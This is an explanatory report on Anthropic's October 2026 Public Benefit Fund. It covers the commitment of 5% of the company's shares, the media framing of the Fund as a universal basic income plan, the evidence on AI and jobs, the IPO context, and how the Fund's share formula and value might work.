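# Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and universal basic income

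## What did Anthropic announce in October 2026?

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (the Fund) is an entity through which Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, plans to give away part of its stock. Anthropic announced it on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading publicly. The company said it would commit 5% of its shares if its stockholders approved, and that its board could add more as the company grew in value. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put Anthropic's value at its stock market debut at $1.5 trillion, 5% of which is $75 billion.

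Anthropic said the Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to some groups of people. Because of the second possibility, The Blaze, a conservative US news site, described the plan as a fund for universal basic income (UBI), though Anthropic had not promised a UBI. A UBI is a regular cash payment to everyone in a population, with no means test or work requirement.

The main dates, all in 2026, are:

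- 10 June: Anthropic commits $200 million to research on the economic effects of AI.
- 18 October: Anthropic announces the Fund.
- 26 October: Anthropic files its public prospectus, the document a company must lodge with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public.
- 30 October: The Blaze publishes its article.
- 19 November: Anthropic's shares trade for the first time, on the Nasdaq exchange.

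### What Anthropic committed

The commitment is in shares, so its value depends on Anthropic's value. A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Someone who holds 5% of the shares owns 5% of the company and usually receives 5% of whatever it pays out to its owners. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and after that anyone can trade them on an exchange.

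When a company creates new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the total, which is called dilution. Someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10% of it; if the company issues five more, those 10 shares are about 9.5%. Anthropic priced its own offering at $83 a share on 18 November and sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, while existing holders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). By the time the sale closed two days later, the banks running it had also bought the 147 million extra shares they had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). A $1.5 trillion company at $83 a share has roughly 18 billion shares, so the 1.1 billion that Anthropic sold are about 6% of the total, and earlier holders' stakes shrank by about that proportion. If Anthropic creates new shares for the Fund, those will dilute other holders in the same way.

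Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that the law requires to balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its public prospectus, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic must also weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects. These duties do not require Anthropic to give away stock, so the Fund goes beyond them. The Fund will be a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible legal entity. Anthropic will own all of it, and it will not be bound by the rules for charities.

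In its blog post of 18 October, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the 5% "will be committed today", on the condition that stockholders approve. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, quoted Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, describing the move as "more of an intention to do things in the future". On 22 November, with the shares already trading, Pollard still wrote that Anthropic "plans to dedicate" the 5%.

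The further shares are even less certain. Anthropic's board may, at its discretion, add 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, a report for the news site Semafor, mistakenly said the additions depend on "unspecified revenue targets". The Reuters report in KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* gives the correct condition and adds that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline. Revenue is what customers pay Anthropic, while its value is what investors think the whole company is worth. Investors can lower their valuation of a company even in a year when its sales triple, and the Fund would then gain no shares from the growth in sales.

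Anthropic also said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the "public good" through the Fund and two existing schemes, before any additions to the Fund. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees can also pledge stock, which Anthropic matches. About half of them take part, according to the Associated Press (AP) report in ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

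The Fund accounts for about a quarter of the 20% of stock that Anthropic describes as dedicated to the public good. Pollard valued the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offering price, or about 7.5% of the company. The Fund adds 5%, and the remaining 7 or 8 percentage points presumably come from employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching.

The same AP report miscounted the founders. It credited the company's founding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and "five other cofounders", a total of six rather than the actual seven. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus lists Dario Amodei, company president Daniela Amodei and five others, and Fortune (2026) gave the same count in June. The AP sentence looks like a shortened version of Fortune's, with Daniela Amodei left out.

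### What the Fund might pay for

Anthropic named two possible uses, both introduced with the words "might explore". They are large donations to traditional nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations", meaning money given to people without going through a charity. Anthropic did not say which populations might receive money, how much or how often.

Anthropic was more definite about what will stay out of the Fund. Most of what it counts as mission work will remain inside the company: research on AI safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), applied biomedical research, and discounts on Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions. Anthropic explained that these activities have commercial value as well as public benefit. By that reasoning, the Fund is for spending that the company doesn't expect to bring a direct return. Cash payments to workers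 who have lost their jobs would fit that description better than a research laboratory would.

The one problem Anthropic singled out was AI's effect on workers. It wrote that AI may create enormous economic value but "could also cause instability for many workers". It pointed to the $200 million it had already committed to studying and addressing this problem, and added that "bolder approaches may be needed" given the pace of AI progress. The Fund would be flexible enough to pursue them. At the valuation of the market debut, a 5% stake is worth about 375 times the research money, so the Fund could operate on a much larger scale. But Anthropic did not say what a bolder approach would be. The wording could cover retraining, support for people between jobs, or cash payments.

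Anthropic said that none of the Fund's equity will go to lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad.

Pollard and Grantham-Philips noted that Anthropic had shared little about the kinds of organisations the Fund would support. Anthropic also had not explained how the Fund would turn stock into spendable money. Jay Ritter, who directs a research programme on public offerings at the University of Florida, told them that donations might come from selling shares or, later, from dividends, the cash payments a company makes to its shareholders. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it "hard to talk about any of this because it's all so abstract". Anthropic promised details of the Fund's structure, governance and value thresholds in the following months, and a public-benefit report on progress toward its mission.

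### How the UBI label arose

Anthropic's wording does not describe a UBI, which is a regular payment to everyone, without conditions. Anthropic gave no schedule and wrote of "specific populations". Its only example, the effect of AI on the labour market, suggests help for people whom AI has harmed. Its list of uses doesn't propose a small-scale UBI, such as an unconditional monthly payment to all the residents of one town, but doesn't rule one out.

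On the day of the announcement, the blogger Reece (2026) quoted the sentence about direct distributions, called it "a little mysterious", and wondered what Anthropic had in mind, or whether it knew. Reece did not use the term "basic income", and the early Reuters and AP reports repeated the wording on direct distributions without connecting it to basic income.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares* (2026) joined two sentences from Anthropic's post into a single quotation, so that "labor market impacts" directly followed "direct distributions to specific populations". In the post, the two phrases are in separate paragraphs, and labour market impacts read more naturally as an example of a problem the Fund might tackle than as an example of who might be paid. The Reuters report had listed direct distributions and efforts to help workers as separate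 items. A reader of the joined quotation could easily conclude that Anthropic was thinking of paying people whose jobs AI had taken.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded to the announcement by recommending that Anthropic give the shares "directly to the public", according to the CNBC report that Slashdot excerpted. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) mentioned the Fund alongside Musk's own promise of one SpaceX share for "every kid in America". Neither idea is a basic income, because a one-time gift of shares, which people can keep or sell, is not a regular payment. Still, both involve giving shares to very large groups, while Anthropic had described its plan in much narrower terms.

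On 20 October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips added a third association by covering the Fund alongside a proposal that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had made in April. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth and could distribute the returns directly to people, which is much closer to a universal payment than anything Anthropic had announced. Pollard and Grantham-Philips kept the two plans distinct, but they also reported Mittendorf's point that an LLC, like Anthropic's Fund, can make payouts to individuals that a charity could not.

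The label "universal basic income" appears in *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (Laidlaw, 2026), the Blaze article of 30 October. Laidlaw wrote that AI leaders have said for years that their products will take everyone's job, and that "the elite" will then hand out an allowance called universal basic income. Laidlaw then presented Anthropic's announcement as "a public fund that could make UBI a reality", provided the company stops losing money. The link to UBI therefore came from what AI executives have said about the future of work in general. The only support for it in Anthropic's description of the Fund was the possibility of direct payments.

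The Fund also fits poorly with Laidlaw's own definition of UBI, a social welfare programme in which citizens receive a regular payment to cover the cost of living, probably from a federal or state agency. Anthropic will own the Fund entirely, so it is not a public fund in the usual sense, and the company has offered neither regular payments nor enough to live on. Laidlaw wrote that one company's fund "could" lead to a UBI, but The Blaze presented this in its headline as something "Big Tech plans".

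## Why did Anthropic set up the Fund?

Anthropic's stated reason for the Fund is that AI may create great wealth while making many people's work less secure. Dario Amodei had already made this argument at more length in an essay of 10 June, which Huamani (2026) summarised for the AP in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. Amodei wrote that AI could disrupt the labour market more than earlier technologies did, and for longer. He wrote that the main difficulty in such an economy would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", rather than growth.

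Most people get their income from work. If AI does more of that work, less of the economy's income may go to wages and more to the owners of AI companies and their suppliers. Giving away stock passes on some of that ownership. Stock in an AI company should also be worth most when AI is doing a lot of paid work, which is when Anthropic expects the need to be greatest. But a competitor's AI could displace workers while Anthropic's own shares fall.

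### The Economic Futures Research Fund

The $200 million that Anthropic committed on the day of Amodei's essay goes to the Economic Futures Research Fund, which is separate from the Fund announced in October. The research fund pays outside researchers to study ways of preparing society for AI's economic effects. Huamani found few details available at the time, and Anthropic published a fuller plan on 22 July. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) has five priorities:

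- AI in the workplace. Researchers could vary how firms introduce AI, for example by comparing systems that workers helped to design with systems that managers imposed.
- Retraining and job placement. One idea is a "fire drill", in which selected programmes expand rapidly for job seekers in one US state, to see how well they would work in a major disruption.
- Income support. Anthropic wants studies of changes to unemployment insurance, and of long-running cash payments without conditions.
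- Workers' stakes in growth. Pilots could give people investment accounts, or pay residents a regular return from AI data centres in their community.
- Public investment. Researchers could test the effects of funding jobs in teaching, libraries or community health, or of guaranteeing work to people who have lost their jobs.

Anthropic plans to make most grants between $5 million and $30 million and none below $1 million. At those sizes, $200 million would pay for about 7 to 40 projects. In an earlier programme, which began in 2025, Anthropic offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000. It said it had struggled to manage many small grants and thought large projects would achieve more. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments can apply, but individuals cannot apply on their own behalf. Projects can be anywhere in the world.

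Many of the projects will probably be randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to receive a programme or go without it, then compare the two groups. Anthropic will also pay for pilots without that design, reasoning that the most promising solutions may be ones nobody has tried. It wants researchers to publish what they learn as they go, because AI could change the economy faster than academic journals publish results.

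The income-support priority has the most bearing on the debate over UBI. Anthropic argued that US support for people out of work assumes that joblessness is temporary. Most states pay unemployment benefits for no more than 26 weeks, which helps people between jobs but not those whose occupation has shrunk for good. The research agenda therefore invites trials of unconditional income "at livable levels", lasting long enough to show how people live when they do not depend on work. Researchers would track whether participants keep working, how they spend their time, and their wellbeing, family stability and children's development. These trials would come much closer to a basic income than anything in the October announcement, although each would cover a chosen group and end on a set date.

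By October, Anthropic was calling for bolder approaches, and the $200 million for research is small relative to the problem. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so the money comes to a little over a dollar per person. It can help show which programmes work, but it cannot pay for them on a national scale.

Anthropic announced the Fund less than three months after it published the research agenda, too soon for large field experiments to have produced results. In July it had written that "we don't yet know" how quickly AI will spread through the economy or what the effects will be. In deciding to go beyond research, Anthropic therefore relied on its judgement about where AI is heading, without findings yet on what helps. This is easier to defend for a fund of shares than for a spending programme, because Anthropic can set the shares aside now and choose how to use them once it has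 research results.

### Has AI already cost people their jobs?

Economists usually study this question by estimating each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI can do or is already doing. Programming and customer service are highly exposed, while roofing is not. Economists then check whether employment has changed differently in more exposed occupations than in less exposed ones since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

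The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. In the version released that August, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to people of the same age in the least exposed occupations. Employment of software developers of that age was nearly 20% below its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

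Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, so a few years of poor sales at the firms using the most AI would not by themselves produce the result. They also found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms, which had hired heavily during the pandemic. Causes that affect only junior staff in exposed occupations are harder to exclude. If a firm stopped hiring young programmers because it already had too many, its payroll records would look much the same as if AI were the reason.

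In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic's own economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. They measured exposure using what AI models could do in principle and what people were actually using Claude for at work, then combined this measure with data from the US government's monthly household survey. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 had become roughly 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, but that result was only just statistically significant.

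Anthropic's interests could push its research in either direction. Amodei has warned of job losses for years, and a finding of large losses would have supported those warnings. But Anthropic also sells AI to employers, which gives it a reason to welcome reassuring results. The household survey is public, so other economists can check the unemployment finding.

In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect. The researchers surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers and journalists, in late 2023 and 2024, and matched the answers to government records of pay and hours. Workers who used AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but their earnings and hours did not change measurably. The first version of the paper ruled out average effects larger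 than 1%.

These results are compatible. A firm can respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners while keeping its existing staff, which barely changes the average worker's pay and hours. Young people who can't find a programming job may not appear in the unemployment figures, because some take other work or stay in education, and the official rate counts only people who are looking for a job. Denmark may also differ from the United States, and the Danish data end earliest.

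All of this evidence is getting old. The Danish surveys ended in 2024 and the payroll records in July 2025, and Anthropic's study came out in March 2026. AI systems have improved a great deal since, especially at carrying out long tasks without supervision. The studies are a good guide to how chatbots had affected employment by the middle of the decade, but a much weaker guide to how AI agents are affecting it in late 2026.

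In May 2025, Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Nothing in the three studies comes near that, but they can't refute the forecast because most of the period it covers is still ahead. According to Huamani, Amodei wrote in June that such warnings were meant to give governments and companies the best chance to adapt. In the same essay, he proposed government measures including taxes on AI companies and a basic income if demand for workers fell permanently.

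Anthropic's wording in October, that AI "could" cause instability, fits the evidence. There is a measurable problem for people starting their careers, and possibly a larger one that nobody has yet measured. Direct payments for workers who have lost their jobs to AI would miss many of the people in the payroll study, because firms never hired them. The same people often can't claim unemployment insurance, which generally requires a record of earnings. Anthropic's research agenda mentions workers who "never qualified" for it.

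### The share offering and public opinion

Observers also pointed to the timing. Anthropic filed confidentially for its offering on 1 June, nine days before the research commitment, and announced the Fund eight days before filing its public prospectus.

Lise Buyer, a partner at Class V Group, which advises companies on going public, told CNBC she thought Anthropic had to announce the plan when it did to prepare for the offering. She said the announcement was also "beneficial from an image perspective" (Liu, 2026, *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*). People buying shares need to know if the company intends to give away 5% of its stock, since the gift could reduce the value of their shares. If Anthropic had already decided on the Fund, it would have had to say so before the sale, whether or not the news was good publicity. Buyer added that people could see the move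 favourably if the money went to retraining or to helping displaced workers find other jobs.

Anthropic had reason to care about its image. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported in August that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Only 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference, and 14% were unsure. The 2026 sample had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the seven-point rise is unlikely to be chance.

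Liu misreported this finding, which was about the long run, by writing that 71% expected fewer jobs "over the next two years". The error may have come from Pew's comparison with its results from two years earlier.

The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Economists have also found some evidence of harm in this age group, though the survey can't show whether people were answering from experience or from what they had read. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life also rose, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, the first time Pew had found a majority in that group. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes to AI had improved for two years and then became less positive in 2026, especially among young adults.

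The surveys measure political pressure on AI companies, not how many jobs AI will eliminate. McClain and Park noted that experts disagree about jobs, with many warning that AI threatens them and others arguing that it creates them. Politicians had noticed the pressure by June. On the day of the research commitment, President Trump told reporters he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, Huamani reported. OpenAI had published its own goals two days earlier, including that the gains from AI should be "widely shared". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had already told investors to watch the Democrats, who were listening to growing discontent about AI and might soon retake Congress. A company in that position could reasonably prefer to design its own way of sharing wealth before a government designed one for it. Anthropic has not said this was a motive.

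There is also evidence that the giving was more than publicity for the offering. The founders' pledge is older than the Fund, and Anthropic says it has matched employees' donations of stock since its founding. In June, Daniela Amodei told Fortune that the co-founders saw philanthropy as part of how the company should be run. The occasion was Claude Corps, a programme in which Anthropic pays people to work at 400 or more host organisations and gives each host a $10,000 grant and free use of Claude. The programme is generous, but it is also marketing, because it introduces hundreds of organisations to Claude. If Anthropic does eventually give away 5% of a $1.5 trillion company, that would be a great deal to spend on its image.

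It was also unclear whether investors would like the Fund. Axios expected that some might value the stock at a discount because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. If so, a large new commitment to the public could just as easily have lowered the offering price as improved the company's reputation.

Anthropic would have made much the same announcement in October whether it was acting out of self-interest or sincere concern, so the announcement isn't good evidence of its motive. How the Fund spends its money will be better evidence. Grants that mainly bring in customers for Claude would suggest self-interest, while payments to people who will never be customers would suggest sincere concern.

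In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus. The omission is not surprising, because a prospectus is meant to inform people who buy shares. Still, Anthropic gave investors a long and legally binding account of what could go wrong for them, while workers got a few sentences in a blog post.

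### Should a company leave the "public good" alone?

The day after the announcement, the conservative US news site Townhall published the opposite complaint. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic's Job Is to Build Better AI*, argued that a company helps society by making its products better or cheaper, which benefits both customers and owners, and that a separate public mission competes with that task. Bolt objected to executives deciding what is good for society and spending other people's money on it, which Bolt described as a few people seeking to "elevate their preferences into a mandate". Bolt wrote that executives are welcome to give away their own wealth.

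By Bolt's own standard, the objection applies only to the Fund and to the stock that Anthropic adds when it matches employees' gifts, because there the company is giving on behalf of all its shareholders. Most of the stock that Anthropic describes as committed to the public good was pledged by the founders or donated by employees from their own shares.

Bolt also wrote that customers pay a company for a product and not for other causes. This part of the argument is weak, because Claude subscribers get the product they paid for. Customers have no more claim over the company's later donations of money or stock than over its dividends, since those decisions belong to its owners.

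The shareholders' case is stronger. If the Fund gives away new shares equal to 5% of the company, and nothing comes back to the business, an investor with $10,000 of stock loses about $500. Bolt assumes that Anthropic's managers have a duty to avoid such losses. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must weigh them against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, including workers whose jobs AI takes over. Even ordinary Delaware companies may give to charity if the gifts are reasonable in size.

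The founders chose this legal form early. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they believed safety and social benefit go together with commercial success, and wanted a structure that committed the company to both. Investors who bought in November had also had a month to read about the Fund, so anyone who wanted a company devoted only to profit could have invested elsewhere.

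Still, the duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets. It would allow a fund of 5%, and it might equally allow one of 1% or 15%. Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over the balance if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, a small holding for an investment fund, so bringing a case would be fairly easy. Winning would be hard, because Delaware judges generally accept the directors' decision if the directors are well informed, have no personal stake in the matter, and have not done something that no sensible person would approve.

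It is also unclear how closely the Fund serves Anthropic's purpose. Paying cash to unemployed people is not obviously a way of developing AI responsibly, but the Fund fits well with Anthropic's broad reading of its purpose. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five goals, the last of which is that "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". A shareholder who preferred a narrower reading could argue that the same money would do more for the mission if Anthropic spent it on safety research.

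Shareholders may not have much say over which reading prevails. Anthropic made the Fund conditional on their approval, but the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. If those rules applied, the founders could approve the Fund even if every other shareholder opposed it. There is little experience of how such arrangements turn out. In an article on a Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, Fortune (2026) counted only three for-profit companies, including Anthropic, that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. Of the other two, one had ended in "spectacular failure" and one had "already melted down once".

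Critics on the other side expect Anthropic to put investors first. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, an article for the technology site Futurism, that Anthropic would answer to shareholders "first and foremost" once it was listed. This is wrong about the company's legal duties, for the reasons given in response to Bolt, but more plausible as a prediction. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have very different legal structures, and concluded that all three choose money over mission when the two conflict, because building AI is so expensive that they must keep investors willing to pay for it.

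The Fund does little to settle that argument. The board can add shares only after Anthropic's value has risen, so the Fund gives the company no reason to sell less AI or release it more slowly. Amodei's worry about jobs doesn't conflict here with the shareholders' interest in growth. A decision that protected workers but reduced its sales, such as refusing to sell a product designed to replace them, would be harder for Anthropic.

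## How does the Fund get its shares, and how large could it become?

Under Anthropic's formula, the Fund starts with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value "above a set baseline". If the board adds shares at every opportunity, the Fund could grow to several times its starting size, depending on what Anthropic meant by "every 50% increase".

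### Two readings of the formula

If the baseline is $1 trillion, the board may add the first 2% when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. The second 2% could become available at $2 trillion if each step adds 50% of the baseline (fixed steps), or at $2.25 trillion if each step raises the previous threshold by 50% (compound steps).

With fixed steps, a company worth *m* times its baseline has passed 2 × (*m* − 1) steps, rounded down. With compound steps, it has passed *n* steps, where *n* is the largest whole number for which 1.5ⁿ is no more than *m*. In both cases, the Fund's stake is 5% plus 2% for each step. The table assumes that the board grants every step, that the Fund keeps all its shares, and that Anthropic issues no other stock.

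| Company value, with a $1 trillion baseline | Fund with fixed steps | Fund with compound steps |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 5%, or $50 billion | 5%, or $50 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 7%, or $105 billion | 7%, or $105 billion |
| $2 trillion | 9%, or $180 billion | 7%, or $140 billion |
| $3 trillion | 13%, or $390 billion | 9%, or $270 billion |
| $10 trillion | 41%, or $4.1 trillion | 15%, or $1.5 trillion |

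Anthropic's wording fits fixed steps slightly better, because people usually measure a percentage increase above a set baseline against that baseline. A company that doubles in value has then risen by 100%, or two steps of 50%.

But fixed steps have odd results if the company grows a lot. Going from 9.5 to 10 times the baseline is growth of only about 5%, yet it would bring the Fund as many shares as the first 50% did. At 12.5 times the baseline, the Fund would have 51% of the company, and everyone else's shares would be worth 6.13 times the baseline. At 13 times, the Fund would have 53%, and everyone else's shares would be worth slightly less, at 6.11 times. From then on, growth would make every shareholder except the Fund poorer. At 25 times, the formula would give the Fund 101% of the company, which is impossible.

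No board is likely to let that happen, so Anthropic must have intended compound steps, a cap, or a board that stops granting shares at some point. With compound steps, the Fund's stake would grow much more slowly, reaching 41% only if Anthropic grew to nearly 1,500 times its baseline.

*Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an article on the machine-run news-checking site The Stochastic Parrot, pointed out the ambiguity two days after the announcement. The ambiguity may not matter much for the next few years, since the two readings differ by only 2% of the company at twice the baseline. The board's discretion matters more, because the board could leave the Fund at 5% under either reading.

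### Approval and the type of shares

The Fund gets nothing unless stockholders approve, and Anthropic did not give a date for the vote when it announced the plan. The condition was easy to miss. The Stochastic Parrot checked six press reports and found it in the text of five but in none of the headlines. Pollard's wording on 22 November suggests that stockholders had not yet approved the plan, though a journalist might use the same words if they had approved it but Anthropic had not yet carried it out.

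A vote before the offering was completed would have been a better test of what investors other than the founders thought of the Fund. The founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, has existed only since then. Zinner (2026) noted in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the offering increased the founders' voting power.

Anthropic also did not say which class of shares the Fund would receive, but its share structure narrows the possibilities. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, lists five classes:

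- Class A, the ordinary shares that the public can buy, with one vote each.
- Class N, which has the same claim on the company's profits as Class A but generally no vote. Most holders are business partners such as Amazon and Google.
- Class T, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elect a majority of the board.
- Class F, the founders' single special share.
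- Class E, which gives employees a vote on a few matters.

The Fund must receive Class A or Class N shares, because Classes T, F and E carry no claim on profits and couldn't fund grants. Class N would suit it well. These shares have no votes, and they generally convert to Class A when the holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated third party, so a charity that received some would have ordinary shares it could keep or sell. Class A would work too, although Delaware law generally prevents a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary.

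Anthropic will almost certainly create new shares for the Fund, which costs it no cash. Buying 5% of the company on the market would have cost about $75 billion at the offering price. Zinner reported that Anthropic already had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments, mostly for computing, due in the twelve months after September. It has just raised money to pay such bills, so it is unlikely to spend a similar amount on its own stock.

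The 5% figure is ambiguous. If Anthropic issues new shares equal to 5% of its existing shares, the Fund will own 5 of every 105 shares, or about 4.8%. For the Fund to own 5% of the enlarged company, Anthropic would have to issue new shares equal to about 5.3% of its existing shares. The difference is worth about $4 billion at the offering price.

The size of the Fund's stake also depends on when Anthropic counts the shares. Anthropic wrote on 18 October that the 5% would be committed "today". In November, it sold shares in its public offering and a further 313 million Class N shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Together, these shares make up nearly 8% of the enlarged company. If Anthropic fixed the Fund's number of shares before the sales, its 5% stake has already shrunk to about 4.6%.

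### What 5% is worth

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, which made the first 5% worth about $48 billion. Since the offering, the value of that 5% has depended on the share price and on which shares are counted.

Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, a guide for the personal finance site Financer, gives two share totals based on the final prospectus. About 13.22 billion shares would exist after the offering and the sale to the seven companies. Adding shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued brings the total to about 18.14 billion, known as the fully diluted total. At $83 a share, Anthropic is worth about $1.10 trillion using the smaller total and about $1.5 trillion using the larger one, which is the figure most news reports used.

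Many of the promised shares are for staff. An option gives an employee the right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share if the employee stays long enough. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) reports 1.77 billion options and 1.07 billion restricted stock units, based on a filing of 10 November. Together they account for 2.85 billion of the 4.92 billion-share difference between Bercea's totals. Bercea described the rest only as other share commitments.

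Those other commitments might include the Fund's shares, which would number about 900 million. If they do, the $1.5 trillion valuation already includes the Fund's shares. If not, the fully diluted total will rise to about 19 billion once the Fund has its 5%.

The table shows what 5% of each total is worth. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the shares closed their first day 17% above the offering price, and Fortune reported that they were about 45% above it on 4 December.

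| Date in 2026 | Share price | 5% of the fully diluted total | 5% of existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November (offering price) | $83 | $75 billion | $55 billion |
| 19 November (close) | about $97 | $88 billion | $64 billion |
| 20 November (close) | $88.91 | $81 billion | $59 billion |
| 4 December | about $120 | $109 billion | $80 billion |

The fully diluted total is the better guide to the whole company's value, because most of the promised shares will eventually exist. It overstates the value a little, since employees must pay Anthropic for the shares they buy with their options. Anthropic has not said which total it will use to calculate the Fund's 5%, and the choice changes the Fund's value by more than a quarter.

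These are also values on paper. The first trade on 19 November was at $111.50, Bercea noted, citing NBC News. At that price, 5% of the fully diluted total was worth $101 billion, but by the next day's close it was worth $20 billion less. The Fund also could not sell all its shares at once at the market price. It would have around 900 million to sell, not far short of the 1.1 billion that Anthropic sold, with the help of more than 20 banks, in the largest IPO on record.

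### Where the baseline might be

Anthropic's choice of baseline could already have made a large difference to the Fund. If the baseline is the May valuation of $965 billion, the first step comes at $1.45 trillion. The second comes at $1.93 trillion with fixed steps or $2.17 trillion with compound steps. Anthropic was worth about $2.18 trillion on a fully diluted basis on 4 December, which is enough for two steps either way, though only just with compound steps. That would let the board raise the Fund's stake to 9%, worth nearly $200 billion.

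If the baseline is instead Anthropic's value at the offering price, the first step comes when the shares reach $124.50. On 4 December they were slightly below that, so the Fund would still have 5%, worth about $109 billion.

The number of steps also depends on how Anthropic measures its value. Counting only existing shares would value the company at about $1.59 trillion on 4 December, enough for one step rather than two with a $965 billion baseline. The board would also need to decide how long the company must stay above a threshold, since a newly listed stock can cross one and fall back the same day.

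If the formula uses the value of the whole company, Anthropic could also move closer to a step just by selling more stock. Zinner put Anthropic's proceeds from the offering and the private sale at about $117 billion after fees, which made the company about 8% more valuable without making any existing share worth more. Shareholders would be diluted by such a sale and again by the Fund. A formula based on the share price would avoid this.

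### Who bears the cost, and when

If the Fund's shares are new, everyone with Class A or Class N shares loses value in proportion to their holding. Amazon and Google would lose the most, since they held 14.6% and 13.4% of the existing shares after the offering, according to Zinner. At $83 a share, giving away 5% of the company would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about $8 billion and Google's by about $7 billion. Both hold Class N shares, so they would have no say in the approval unless the law or Anthropic's charter gives them a vote on this matter.

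Investors can bear the cost long before the Fund spends anything. Someone who expects a company to give away 5% of itself should pay about 5% less for its shares. To the extent that people who bought at $83 took the Fund into account, the cost fell on the founders, employees and earlier investors who already owned Anthropic in October. The later 2% additions were harder to price because buyers didn't know the baseline or how the board would use its discretion.

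Anthropic owns the Fund, so moving shares into it does not by itself take anything out of Anthropic. Under US accounting rules, a company generally does not count shares held by its own subsidiary as outstanding. Other holders' ownership shrinks when the Fund sells the shares or gives them to someone outside the company. If the Fund sold or gave away a tenth of its original holding each year, the dilution from the first 5% would be spread over ten years, at about half a percent of the company a year.

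Gifts of stock can also reduce a company's reported profit. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, an article for the technology news site The Information, Weinberg described a non-cash charity expense that Anthropic reported before the offering. A company records this kind of expense by counting the value of what it gives away as a cost, though it pays out no cash. The expense probably came from Anthropic's matching of employees' donations, since the Fund was still waiting for approval.

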